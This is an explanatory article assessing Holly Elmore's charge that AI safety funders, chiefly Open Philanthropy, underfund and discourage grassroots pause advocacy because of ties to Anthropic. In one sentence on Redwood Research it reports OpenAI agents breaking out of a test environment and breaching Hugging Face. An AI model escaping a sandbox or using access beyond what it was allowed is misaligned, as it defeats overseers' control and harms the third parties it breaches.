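# Holly Elmore's critique that AI safety funders neglect public advocacy

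## Who is Holly Elmore, and what does she say the funders get wrong?

Holly Elmore is an American campaigner who founded and runs PauseAI US, an organisation that stages protests and lobbies Congress for a halt to the development of the most capable AI systems. Since 2023 she has argued that the institutions that fund most AI safety work spend too little on public advocacy and discourage others from trying it, because they are too close to the AI companies and too cautious.

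AI safety is the field that tries to prevent advanced AI from causing catastrophes, including human extinction. Much of its early money and staff came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. The main funder is Coefficient Giving, a grantmaking organisation called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Its largest source of grant money is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Two other funders matter to Elmore's story. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gets most of its money from the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit whose open letter of March 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models.

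Elmore organised the EA group at Harvard from 2014 to 2020, while working on a doctorate in evolutionary biology. She then researched wild animal welfare at Rethink Priorities, a think tank whose main client, she says, was Open Philanthropy. FLI's letter, and polls showing that most Americans supported a pause, led her to turn to AI in the spring of 2023. She left her job and in July asked for $85,000 on Manifund, a website where donors finance charitable projects, to build a popular movement for a moratorium. Her model was the ordinary environmentalist, who is not an expert but understands the main issues and gives green organisations their members and voting blocs. AI safety had no such supporters. She admitted that she knew little about machine learning, but thought the work did not require it.

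PauseAI US grew out of that proposal. It is legally separate from PauseAI Global and the other national groups. Da Rui and Fournes write in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that it also has a different leadership team and approach. Elmore uses "pause" to mean a global, indefinite halt to developing the most capable models until it is safe to proceed. Her group began with protests outside AI company offices in San Francisco. By mid-2026 she had moved to Washington, and most of the group's effort went into getting constituents to talk to their elected representatives.

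### The case she made in 2023

Elmore explained her reasoning in *The Case for AI Safety Advocacy to the Public*, an essay posted in September 2023 on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site. Her argument depends on a distinction between two ways of seeking change. The inside game means working within the system, for example by taking a job at an AI company or advising officials. The outside game means putting pressure on the system from outside, through protests, petitions and mass calls to legislators.

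She argued that AI safety had, understandably, relied almost entirely on the inside game. Until 2023 most people dismissed the danger as science fiction. It lay outside the Overton window, the range of policies that the public and politicians regard as acceptable to discuss, so an appeal to the public would have failed. The field's preference for technical work also favored the inside game.

After ChatGPT's release, polls found majority support for slowing or pausing AI. Following FLI's letter, YouGov found 58 to 61% support for a pause on AI research, depending on the wording, and Rethink Priorities repeated the poll and got 51%. In an August 2023 poll by the AI Policy Institute and YouGov, 76% of American adults said they worried about extinction risks from machine intelligence, and 82% wanted development to go slowly and deliberately. Elmore took these figures to mean that half the range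 of possible tactics was now available and almost unused. The polls are good evidence that people would listen, but her plan needed people who would call a senator, which takes more effort than agreeing with a pollster.

She then argued that outside pressure makes insiders stronger. One of her examples was the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which needed companies' permission to test their models for dangerous abilities. She wrote that if the public were alarmed enough, companies might beg for the tests. Legislators facing industry lobbyists could point to their own voters, and voluntary safety pledges would start to earn companies some credit with a sceptical public. Even cumbersome regulation would help, she argued, because the aim was delay. She noted that US federal agencies take 3.4 years on average to finish an environmental assessment, and that some experts thought catastrophe might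 be only five years away.

Her main example came from animal welfare. The Humane League campaigns for food companies to adopt modest reforms, such as larger cages. Activists from Direct Action Everywhere, a more radical group, break into factory farms at night, take animals and film what they find. A company has more reason to settle with the Humane League when the alternative is being raided and filmed. Several people had told Elmore they would prefer "a Humane League for AI" to her own idea. She answered that the Humane League itself holds protests, and that harsher groups helped create the conditions in which it gets results. EA donors could leave radical animal advocacy to others because others were already doing it, but no one was doing the equivalent in AI safety.

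The example explains a mechanism but does not show that it works. Elmore did not compare companies that had faced radicals with companies that had not, and she granted that causes are hard to prove in social change. PauseAI US also does not fill the same role as Direct Action Everywhere. Elmore has since said that she threw out the founders of another group, Stop AI, because they wanted illegal and disruptive protests. Her organisation combines a radical demand with lawful methods, and the animal example does not show which of the two influences a company.

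Elmore favored the demand "Pause AI" because it is short and hard to misread in a harmful way. "Align AI" would require the public to judge a subtle technical problem, she wrote, and "regulate AI" could mean almost anything. Advocates would set out the law's purpose and leave legislators to write the details. She also thought a pause was enforceable, since few companies could afford to train the largest models and one firm, Nvidia, made nearly all the chips. She expected the demand to do good even if no pause followed. It would move the Overton window by making licensing or mandatory testing look moderate. It would also shift the burden of proof, so that companies would have to show their products were safe, whereas critics now have to show that they are dangerous.

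Elmore called the politicising of AI the biggest downside of advocacy. She imagined Donald Trump adopting the slogan "Pause AI" and his opponents moving towards the other camp overnight. She replied that AI would become political whatever safety advocates did, and that a broad coalition would be harder to identify with one party. But even if an issue is bound to turn partisan, campaigners may still affect how soon that happens and which side each party takes.

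Elmore also took seriously a technical objection called hardware overhang. If a pause limits computing power while algorithms keep improving, AI abilities could jump past anything people are ready for when training resumes with better algorithms and far more computing power. Elmore allowed that this could conceivably make a pause too dangerous. To reduce this risk, she suggested raising the permitted computing power in small, scheduled steps, and she judged that a pause would on balance provide more time.

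### How the charge hardened

At first, she did not accuse anyone of bad faith. In a July comment on Manifund (2023), she described people in AI safety as "biased against political advocacy". She reported that several of them had said they were afraid to do things the AI companies disliked, in case the companies stopped cooperating with their organisations or with ARC. She attributed the bias to their training in technical research or quiet policy work, senior people's memories of a time when the public would not listen, and strategies that needed the companies' goodwill. She thought those strategies were worth keeping, as long as somebody else made the blunt demand. In her September essay, she warned more sharply that industry could capture people who depended on it for pay or access, but she still presented the outside game as a complement to the inside game.

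In late 2024, Elmore canvassed for PauseAI US in the EA Forum's donation election, in which readers vote on which charities should receive a pot of money. She wrote that Open Philanthropy "will not fund us for political reasons", a phrase that can be read in more than one way. In the same thread she called PauseAI US a political organisation that many charitable funders exclude, and a foundation may avoid such groups for reasons unrelated to AI companies, such as legal caution or concern for its reputation.

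Elmore's language became moral in 2025. In an April post, *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted* (Elmore, 2025), she told safety-minded employees of the leading companies that they were deluded and should quit. In June, in *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, she said EA had a "courage problem" and complained of people who turned down her grant applications because they disliked protests. A former OpenAI employee replied in support, saying that money and status influence even people who think they are immune.

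Another reader brought up Carl Shulman, a researcher who had argued that an early pause would use a lot of political capital for little benefit, and might use up a chance that would be more valuable later. Elmore answered that Shulman had since told her he meant unilateral pauses. She added that anyone who wants a pause at any date has to start asking for it now. She considered the timing argument an excuse for staying friendly with the industry, but a funder with no loyalty to any company could also turn down pause advocacy for that reason.

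That November Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Open Philanthropy, announced that he was joining Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In the long post announcing his move, he wrote that there was a significant probability that such companies' technology would destroy humanity's future. Elmore publicly called him a "sellout" and dismissed the post as "grade A cope". The journalist Mordechai Rorvig then interviewed her for Foom magazine. In his introduction to *The moral critic of the AI industry*, he wrote that he had been inclined to understand Carlsmith's decision, but that her verdict made him wonder whether he had been too forgiving.

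Her most serious accusation came a few weeks later, in the EA Forum post *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*. The post almost certainly dates from the last weeks of 2025, since it looks back on the forum's 2025 donation election and ahead to a 2026 budget, and her farewell to the forum was online by the end of December. She wrote that in 2023 Open Philanthropy had given her "nonsensical reasons" for not exploring a pause, either as a policy or as a subject for advocacy. She said she now knew that it had done so because it served Anthropic's interests, and that its staff had lied to her. In a follow-up, *You can just leave EA*, she added that Open Philanthropy dictated what think tanks such as Rethink Priorities researched and whether they could share the results. She said that wanting to please Open Philanthropy had clouded her own thinking while she worked at Rethink Priorities.

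Her farewell post, *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye*, extended the charge to EA at large, which she now called a facet of the enemy. Some of her own supporters objected, including one who had given PauseAI $30,000. Another reader cited a survey of forum users in which 13% wanted artificial general intelligence never built, 26% wanted some form of pause immediately, and only 5% wanted to accelerate. The survey is evidence against a charge aimed at the whole movement, but it does little to answer her narrower complaint that a small core in the San Francisco Bay Area and Washington controls the money and sets the trends. Among funders, she accused only Open Philanthropy of serving Anthropic, and she named FLI and SFF as backers of PauseAI US.

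She gave her fullest account in mid-2026, to the podcast host Liron Shapira in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*. She knew from her years at Rethink Priorities that the way to pitch Open Philanthropy a new cause was to raise it in conversation and see whether the funder would look into it. Open Philanthropy paid for brief studies of many causes, some of which she thought bizarre, so its refusal to study public advocacy puzzled her. Later she noticed how many people went from its technical safety programmes to jobs in the industry. Holden Karnofsky, its first chief executive, had also gone to Anthropic. She said she had learned that Open Philanthropy privately called Anthropic "our player".

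Elmore does not say in either account what the reasons were. This matters because she told Shapira both that Open Philanthropy's staff had said untrue things and that their objection did not make sense, and a funder can honestly give a poor reason. She inferred the motive afterwards from the careers of people she knew and from a private remark, which she reports without saying who passed it on. She may have guessed right, but she describes a funder that declined to explore a subject in 2023, and the link to Anthropic is her later interpretation.

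Her view of insiders had also changed, which changed her argument for advocacy. In 2023 she saw protest as a way to give people negotiating with companies more leverage. By the end of 2025 she expected meaningful technical safety work only after a pause, under outside regulation, and in 2026 she said that nobody serious about safety could work at Anthropic. If she is right, few insiders remain at the companies for advocacy to help, so the case for it has to rest mainly on its effect on voters and the legislators who answer to them.

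Elmore often makes four claims together. She says that public advocacy gets too little money for what it could achieve, and that funders and senior figures have actively discouraged people from trying it. She blames ties to AI companies for this. She also holds that outside pressure works, both by helping people inside institutions and by influencing the public. Accepting one of these claims doesn't require accepting the others. A foundation with no link to Anthropic might refuse to fund protests because it expected them to backfire. Even if a foundation refused because of close ties to Anthropic, it could still be right about the protests.

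## Has public advocacy been short of money and support?

In July 2023, Elmore requested $85,000 on Manifund to last six months. Of this, $50,000 was for salary and the rest was for travel, events and a reserve. Greg Colbourn, a private donor, had already given her enough to live on for two months. She had applied to other funders but had received nothing from them yet. She trimmed her plan to activities that a charity may pay for, because American law limits how much charities can spend on lobbying.

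By November 2024 PauseAI US had three staff and costs of just under $300,000 a year, mostly salaries. SFF had given it several "speculation grants", which are quick grants outside SFF's main funding round, but then gave it nothing in the main round, which Elmore said surprised her. The group had enough money to last until the end of December, and she appealed for $150,000 to keep it going until the middle of 2025. According to Manifund's *PauseAI US 2025 through Q2*, the appeal raised $100,000, enough for a little over a third of the coming year. Colbourn gave $90,000 as a single bitcoin. The other donors together gave about $10,000, enough for less than two weeks.

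A year later the group's finances were more secure. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, Elmore projected a budget of $440,000 for 2026. She hoped to raise $1 million to build a reserve and add to the staff of three. In May 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) listed a grant of $200,000, nearly half the projected budget, but did not give the period it covers.

Research organisations receive much larger sums. Coefficient Giving awarded $36,566,000 in November 2025 to Redwood Research, which works on keeping AI systems from doing serious damage even if they are trying to (known as AI control), according to TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). The grant is 83 times PauseAI US's budget for 2026, but it has no stated period and probably covers several years, so that ratio overstates the gap. A 2022 grant allows a fairer comparison. Open Philanthropy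 gave Redwood $10.7 million over 18 months, or about $7.1 million a year, roughly 16 times what PauseAI US planned to spend in 2026. At the 2022 rate, the newer grant would last about five years.

A sixteenfold difference doesn't prove that either organisation has the wrong amount. Redwood's work has obvious uses. For example, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and breached the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in Redwood and one other organisation to investigate. The near-closure of 2024 is better evidence of whether PauseAI US was short of money. The group had three employees and almost no rivals in organising American protests for a pause. It came within weeks of running out of money, and one man's bitcoin kept it open.

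Elmore said in late 2025 that PauseAI US was not having particular trouble raising money, given its stage, especially as she had never raised money before and did all the fundraising herself. She was replying to a forum reader who had cited the group's "fundraising challenges" as a sign that the main funders were unenthusiastic, and who then withdrew the remark. She said the group had many funders, including FLI and SFF. She thought its finances were probably healthier than those of most EA charities, which in her view get all their money from Open Philanthropy or the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller EA grantmaker.

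A year earlier, Elmore had told the same forum, in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, that the group had "no big funders". SFF had just passed it over, so both statements may have been accurate when she made them. But they make it hard to say that the whole funding establishment shut out PauseAI US, since one very large funder refused it and two others gave it money.

### The rest of the field

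A funder might turn down PauseAI US for reasons particular to that group, so the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) is a useful second case. It sought strong laws by conventional means, lobbying Congress for a licensing system in which independent auditors would test the most powerful models. In two years it held 406 meetings with congressional staff, and three offices accepted its changes to their draft bills. It closed in 2025 because it ran out of money. SFF had funded it more than once, but the other big grantmakers apparently had not.

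A former CAIP employee who wrote about the closure at first assumed that funders opposed advocacy in general, but later decided that this was too strong. People who knew the funders mostly blamed CAIP itself, which had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that did not suit them, and lost two members of its founding team early. The former employee knew of no funder that had rejected CAIP without at least a brief evaluation, but still thought that funders asked much more of advocacy groups than of research groups. CAIP's closure is therefore weak evidence that funders are hostile to advocacy, and better evidence that an advocacy group had few backers to turn to once it had made mistakes.

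Jason Green-Lowe, CAIP's executive director, counted the full-time-equivalent staff working on American AI governance and estimated that there were three researchers for every advocate. His former colleague thought five to one was more realistic. Green-Lowe thought the ratio was backwards. In his view, people already understood why AI companies had bad incentives, and the hard part was the political work of changing those incentives.

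Any such count depends on who qualifies as an advocate. CAIP's own writers produced research reports, which it then handed to congressional staff at briefings, so they could be counted as either researchers or advocates. Green-Lowe also had a stake in the answer because he led an advocacy group that needed money. Some readers disputed what he concluded from the ratio. One argued that AI companies would gladly adopt a good technical solution to the safety problem, and that many people thought this a better bet than trying to out-lobby an industry with hundreds of billions of dollars. Green-Lowe answered that he had no complaint about technical research and was comparing people who study AI policy with people who try to get it enacted.

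The former CAIP employee also estimated that less than 2% of the money in published AI safety grants went to direct lobbying. Funders don't publish every grant, and some say they may leave out political ones, so the estimate for the true share ranged from 1 to 15%. Someone familiar with the funding suggested 2.5% as a best guess, which would be $20 million a year out of a rough total of $800 million for all AI safety work.

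This share looks much more lopsided than Green-Lowe's ratio, partly because it compares advocacy with all AI safety work, including the technical research he left out. It also covers only organisations whose main purpose is political advocacy. Donors to those organisations get no tax deduction, and many foundations cannot fund them. PauseAI US has charitable status, so the $20 million may not include it. The same writer also counted more than ten fellowships that prepared people for AI safety research and none that led directly into advocacy.

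Grassroots advocacy, meaning advocacy by ordinary volunteers and constituents, receives far less money than lobbying. Da Rui and Fournes wrote in mid-2026 that PauseAI Global had operated on less than $600,000 in total since 2023, while building a presence in more than 15 countries. They expected its money to run out in October 2026, and said it could survive on $300,000 a year and grow as planned on $1 million a year. *One year of PauseAI UK* reported that PauseAI Global could fund the British group until the end of June 2026, and that the group had no funding lined up after that.

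Da Rui and Fournes also reported that about 200 people applied to volunteer each month, more than the whole federation could take in. They were asking for donations, so they had a reason to stress unmet demand. But if the number is about right, the organisation lacked paid organisers more than interested people, and more money could fix that shortage.

The shortage had not ended by late 2026. *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026), a roundup of grassroots groups published on 25 November, called them very underfunded compared with other parts of AI safety. Gates argued that a group used to scarcity may pass up chances to do something ambitious, and that new money would help most if it arrived within weeks. Gates is not a neutral judge, having founded a grassroots group called Humans in Control. The groups mostly wrote their own entries, and nobody checked them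 independently. Still, Gates had moved to another employer by then, and reached much the same view of grassroots funding that Elmore had held since 2023.

### The money that went into elections

Gates also wrote that the gap in grassroots funding was "not common knowledge". One likely reason is that a lot of money had just gone into a different kind of political work. Grassroots groups recruit volunteers, hold protests and get constituents to contact their representatives. Expert lobbyists, such as CAIP's staff, meet officials themselves. Media work, which Gates also thought was underfunded, tries to inform the public through journalism, videos and advertising. Election spending helps or attacks candidates, often through political action committees (PACs), including super PACs, which can raise unlimited sums.

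In 2026, election spending became the well-funded part of AI safety advocacy. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that Public First Action, a group with several PACs that support AI safeguards, had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, a quarter of it in the previous ten days. The total is about 180 times PauseAI US's annual budget and four times the $20 million that the former CAIP employee had guessed for a year of direct lobbying.

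Public First had support from Anthropic, and other safety PACs also had funding. Less than three weeks before the November midterms, Hashim and Irwin (2026) described several newer ones in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. Guardrails Alliance had just announced $1.65 million in donations, and Tomorrow Together announced $4 million in spending. Some of the safety PACs' money came from employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. Leading the Future, the industry-backed super PAC they opposed, had started in 2025 with more than $100 million but had spent only $28.4 million. It reported no new donations in the latest quarter.

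These sums contradict a broad version of Elmore's complaint. By 2026, donors who cared about AI safety were willing to spend heavily and publicly on politics. But the money went to PACs, whose methods and aims differ from hers. A PAC can pay for advertisements without building local groups or training volunteers. The safety PACs also backed candidates who favored regulating AI, a much more moderate demand than the indefinite halt she wants. Her complaint is strongest for grassroots work, and it was stronger still in 2023 and 2024, before the election money arrived.

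### Did people discourage it?

Elmore also says that people in EA discouraged public advocacy, not just that they failed to fund it. She cites, among other examples, a reprimand from the EA Forum's moderators, after which she mostly stopped commenting. She felt they had told her that she could not make her case if it made people feel bad. By her own account, though, they objected to her being upset with other members for "being the problem". That same week the forum curated one of her posts, highlighting it for readers. The moderators seem to have objected more to how she spoke to people than to what she was arguing for.

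Elmore also complained that EAs stayed away from her protests and then cited the low turnout as a reason to dismiss a pause. Anyone who did both was being unfair to her. But people who stay away are not necessarily discouraging others, and she did not say who had made the turnout argument or how often she had heard it.

The forum's votes suggest more support. A reader who looked through about two years of her posts on AI found that, on average, they had received a good deal of net approval. Her April 2025 post about selling out to AI companies scored only 3 from 60 votes, so it must have drawn many votes in each direction. Two comments in which she accused EA of being too cosy with the industry scored 51 and 39. The reader thought that sharply worded posts usually lose votes on the forum, whatever their merits.

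Elmore answered that younger and less involved readers like the idea of a pause, much as the public does, and that the hostility comes from the movement's Bay Area core. Forum votes cannot settle this, because if a small number of people decide who gets jobs and grants, their disapproval could put someone off advocacy even when most readers approve. One reader of her farewell post, *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye*, did not fully agree with her but thought that conformity and fear of social risk were the main reasons more people did not openly oppose working at AI companies. That remark concerns criticism of people's jobs, but protesting outside a company's office carries a similar social risk for someone with friends who work there.

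Her group, PauseAI US, also did well in the forum's 2024 donation election. The *Donation Election Discussion Thread* listed it among the organisations just behind the three leaders as voting neared its end, but it did not finish in the top three. According to *2024 Donation Election Results* (2024), 485 people voted, and the winners were two animal welfare organisations and Rethink Priorities, Elmore's former employer.

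Elmore later wrote that the election had been worth her time financially but had brought in little for the effort. She had answered many demanding questions and won no prize money, although some readers of the discussion gave separately. On her fundraising post, readers had asked what her lobbying would add to the work of existing groups, whether her lobbyist had relevant experience, and how she would avoid making AI a partisan issue. A careful donor might ask any political group the same questions. She came to see such demands for rigor as a way for people to avoid thinking about a pause. The organisers invited her back in 2025, but she declined, mainly because she had no time.

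Elmore was sometimes too quick to see people as opponents. When a reader criticised the tone of *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she accused him of threatening not to care about the problem because she had made him uncomfortable. Another reader pointed out that this critic had worked with one of her staff on a project arguing for grassroots outreach to Congress, and was the sort of person she might want to hire. The exchange is relevant to her reports of hostility, because some of what she took for opposition to advocacy was opposition to how she addressed people.

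At least one EA institution openly recruited people for this kind of work. *Apply to CEEALAR to do AGI moratorium work* offered free accommodation, food and a stipend to anyone campaigning for a global moratorium, and listed protests among the activities it would support. But Colbourn, who paid for Elmore's first two months and gave the $90,000, also founded CEEALAR. Much of the early support for pause campaigning within EA came from him, which makes the offer weaker evidence that the community was welcoming.

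Prominent figures were encouraging public action much more openly by the end of 2026. 80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that grew out of EA and gives career advice, including on AI safety. On 25 November its podcast host, Rob Wiblin, published *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (Wiblin, 2026), a list of things that people who cannot change jobs can do about AI risk. He urged readers to tell friends and colleagues about their fears, speak up on social media, and write to, call and visit their elected representatives. He argued that large majorities already think AI is advancing dangerously fast but do not yet treat it as one of their most important issues. He wrote that only a broad movement could show politicians what ordinary people think, because there are far too few AI professionals. Elmore had said much the same when she asked for her first $85,000.

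The AI researcher Katja Grace was planning something similar that month. *Memo* (Grace, 2026) proposed a membership group called Firebell, whose members would endorse a statement that AI is an emergency and then "make noise" about it. Her suggestions ranged from talking to relatives at Thanksgiving to ringing bells outside AI companies when they took another dangerous step. The proposal was still a draft on which she wanted comments, and an article by Wiblin does not fund organisers. Gates published his appeal for money for the existing grassroots groups on the same day as his list.

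## Do ties to AI companies explain the funders' choices?

Open Philanthropy has ties to Anthropic that are mostly public. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and was once the roommate of her brother Dario, its chief executive. Karnofsky and Alexander Berger ran Open Philanthropy together from 2021. Karnofsky gave up the post after a leave of absence, as he announced on 27 July 2023 in *Alexander Berger is Now Sole CEO of Open Philanthropy*. He stayed on to work on AI strategy until the spring of 2024, when he left for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2024), he explained that he no longer had much to do with grantmaking and wanted to end any confusion about it, especially given his marriage. He kept his seat on Open Philanthropy's board. In January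 2025 he joined Anthropic to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of powerful models (Mathews and Goldman, *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband*, 2025).

Elmore says Open Philanthropy turned her away in 2023. Berger was in sole charge from late July of that year, but Karnofsky was still on the staff and was promoting a different kind of pause. Under his plan, companies would watch for early signs of dangerous abilities and commit in advance to stop if their protections were not ready. Someone who sincerely preferred that plan had a reason to be unenthusiastic about an immediate halt. Anthropic also had a reason to prefer the plan, since the company could keep developing models in the meantime.

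When Karnofsky announced his move to Carnegie, a reader guessed he might be among the ten people with the most money to lose from a pause. He replied that his wife did not plan to sell all her shares, partly because they carried important voting rights. He also thought selling would make little difference, because he could not claim to be impartial while married to the company's president. He said the world would pause AI development if it were up to him, and that the measures he favored would, if anything, lower the shares' value.

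Another tie involved Luke Muehlhauser, who oversaw Open Philanthropy's work on AI governance and policy, where a proposal for pause advocacy would most naturally have gone. He was also one of Anthropic's four directors in October 2023, when Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Muehlhauser held no financial interest in the company, according to Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, but as a director he still had a duty to it.

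Dustin Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, which Jaan Tallinn led. Moskovitz told Politico that he had invested to promote safety, and pledged to put all returns back into his philanthropy. The pledge removes the motive of personal profit, but his causes would still get more money if Anthropic's value rose. Open Philanthropy also gave $30 million to OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, in 2017, and Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board from then until 2021. Levine said the grant was to support safety work, and denied that money motivated Open Philanthropy, its funders or its grantees.

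Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy at the end of October 2025 to join Anthropic. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, said he would help design Claude's character and the document setting out how it should behave. He accepted shares in Anthropic and already owned other stocks that rise and fall with AI. He planned to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave or see the shares fall, but he acknowledged some risk that they would distort his incentives. One reader asked why someone with that job would take a stake that might lose value if he judged Claude unsafe.

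His move came two years too late to explain the refusal, but it is an example of the pattern that made Elmore suspicious. If grantmakers think they might want a job at Anthropic, they may hesitate to fund its opponents. To show that this happens, she would need to know how many people make the move and whether their decisions differed from their colleagues'. Among other staff, Jacob Trefethen left for the OpenAI Foundation, and Julian Hazell, who made grants in AI governance, left for another funder.

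Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* called for disclosing such ties internally. It explained that ruling out every grant with a personal connection would mean losing some of the best ones. Grant investigators listed their close relationships and financial interests, updated the list at least once a year, and told the people who approved grants about any that were relevant. This procedure works best when there is a grant to approve, but Elmore complains that Open Philanthropy would not explore her subject at all, and such a decision may never reach the stage where disclosure is required. Because the disclosures were internal, outsiders also can't check whether anyone declared an interest in Anthropic when the subject of a pause came up.

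### What Anthropic's listing would change

Anthropic's planned stock market listing would make its staff and founders some of the largest potential donors to AI safety. In March 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported that all seven co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. At the company's $380 billion valuation at the time, the pledges would be worth about $37.8 billion. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) cited an estimate that the listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in charitable assets. Berger calculated that if donors spent a tenth of that each year, they would give away roughly $40 billion.

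Coefficient Giving hopes to advise some of these donors, and it invites people who can give at least $250,000 a year to work with it. Smith described it as a favourite of Anthropic executives. Berger said it was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and had less personally at stake in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI than others did. Still, an organisation that advises donors has a reason to avoid offending them. Coefficient's predecessor depended on a Facebook fortune in 2023, so the prospect of Anthropic donations is a much weaker explanation for what Elmore says happened then than for the organisation's choices now.

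Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient, thought PauseAI was unlikely to receive much of the new money. Groups that test models or do alignment research seemed better placed, because their work helps Anthropic look responsible. Some groups have rules against accepting such money. METR, which evaluates AI models, refuses donations from AI companies and their executives. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* pointed out that a fall in AI share prices would shrink the budget for scrutinizing AI companies. Anthropic's employees differ in their views, though, and those who favor a pause could fund advocacy for one themselves.

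### How the funders explain themselves

Elmore's accusation concerns private conversations, but Trevor Levin of Open Philanthropy discussed her work publicly in the same year. In December 2023, a reader asked him for his opinion of several advocacy groups. Levin stressed that he spoke only for himself and said he was unsure what to think of Elmore and PauseAI. He liked a protest at which activists gave Meta employees copies of a research paper, because he thought it might start useful thinking inside the company. He also agreed with much of Elmore's case for telling the public about catastrophic risks.

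Levin found the demand for a pause "complicated". He thought some policies called a pause might be good and others bad. The public seemed to support the idea, but it might put off the experts policymakers usually defer to. It might also lead to useful discussion of narrower rules. He worried that activists like these sometimes overstated or oversimplified their claims.

These doubts make sense whether or not someone who has them cares about Anthropic's success, but they may not be the reasons Open Philanthropy gave Elmore in private. Levin also said his employer liked the idea of funding advocacy but had been slow to hire people who understood it. He admitted that it had published less of its thinking than would be ideal, which he blamed on an increasingly hostile environment. Rejected applicants therefore had to guess why it had turned them down.

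Muehlhauser complained about such guesses in late 2024. He wrote that Open Philanthropy turned down most of the opportunities it saw, and that most explanations he had heard for particular refusals were wrong. He said staff often thought a project was good but better suited to another funder, or had other priorities that quarter. He added that some organisations might prefer money from a funder with no connections to AI companies. That would be a sensible reason to refer PauseAI US to another funder, though he did not mention the group.

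Muehlhauser also denied that Open Philanthropy protected the companies. He thought they were creating enormous risks and taking inadequate precautions, and that his grantees criticised them too rarely. Several grantees did so regularly, he said, and some advocated policies that nearly all the leading companies seemed to oppose. But he said most of the money had gone to training people and producing basic knowledge, because his team was unsure how large the risks were and what would reduce them. A funder that uncertain would probably hesitate to back a campaign for one drastic policy. Muehlhauser had a conflict of interest himself, as a former or current Anthropic director, but others can easily check his claims about grantees' public statements.

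Since then the organisation has warmed to advocacy in general. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), published a month before the organisation changed its name, noted that political appetite for advocacy and communications had grown and led to promising new projects. It also acknowledged that some outstanding opportunities fell outside what Good Ventures would fund, and that other donors could correct its blind spots. In December 2025 Coefficient Giving advertised for a grantmaker to strengthen strategic communications in AI governance. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* listed policy advocacy in neglected countries among the gaps funders had yet to fill.

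None of this is support for grassroots organising. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, covered six subject areas, from technical standards to international agreements. All six involved research or policy development, although exceptional proposals on other subjects could qualify. Later that year, Coefficient Giving said in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it was on track to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety in 2026. It described new institutes, larger grants and faster decisions, but did not mention protests or PauseAI.

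### What each explanation predicts

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, offers an explanation that has little to do with Anthropic. *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* (TelleenLawton, 2025), a podcast summary, reports that Habryka thinks Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. In Habryka's account, Open Philanthropy's staff did not talk to Moskovitz enough to argue for exceptions, so a project had to be obviously safe for his reputation as well as good. Open Philanthropy declined to take part in the podcast and sent a written response. Habryka also has a grievance against Open Philanthropy, which stopped funding all of Lightcone's work except LessWrong.

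If he is right, Good Ventures should also have avoided awkward causes that have nothing to do with AI companies, and it did. In 2024 it withdrew from several areas that together made up less than 5% of its annual giving. According to a reader who knew about the cuts, they included farmed shrimp and wild animal welfare, which Elmore had once researched. Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures also declined to support some right-of-centre advocacy on AI policy. In October 2025 it became open again to funding work on whether AI systems deserve moral consideration, and to funding a wider range of right-of-centre policy work.

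Moskovitz gave a broader explanation than reputation. He said that each cause he supported took some of his limited energy, and that he found this harder when he lacked conviction. His example was funding insect welfare instead of work on chickens, cows or pigs. Under either explanation, PauseAI US would have been a difficult grant. It protests outside companies' offices, its director publicly criticises people by name, and Moskovitz might not have wanted to defend its central demand.

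Habryka has also been too pessimistic about what Open Philanthropy would fund. In 2024 he guessed, with some uncertainty, that Redwood Research could no longer get funding from it. Redwood received its largest known grant the following year, and Coefficient's staff have since recommended another $70 million over two years. His explanation also doesn't rule out ties to AI companies as a factor, because a donor may care especially about his reputation among their employees. Habryka thought that criticising Anthropic was slightly risky for a grantee, mainly if the critic told the company to stop altogether.

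Open Philanthropy has funded the Humane League, which also holds protests, so a general dislike of protest would not explain much. Its ties to the companies the Humane League targets were not comparable to its ties to AI companies, which helps Elmore's case. But the Humane League had a record of winning reforms from companies, while Elmore was just starting out in 2023 and had no such record.

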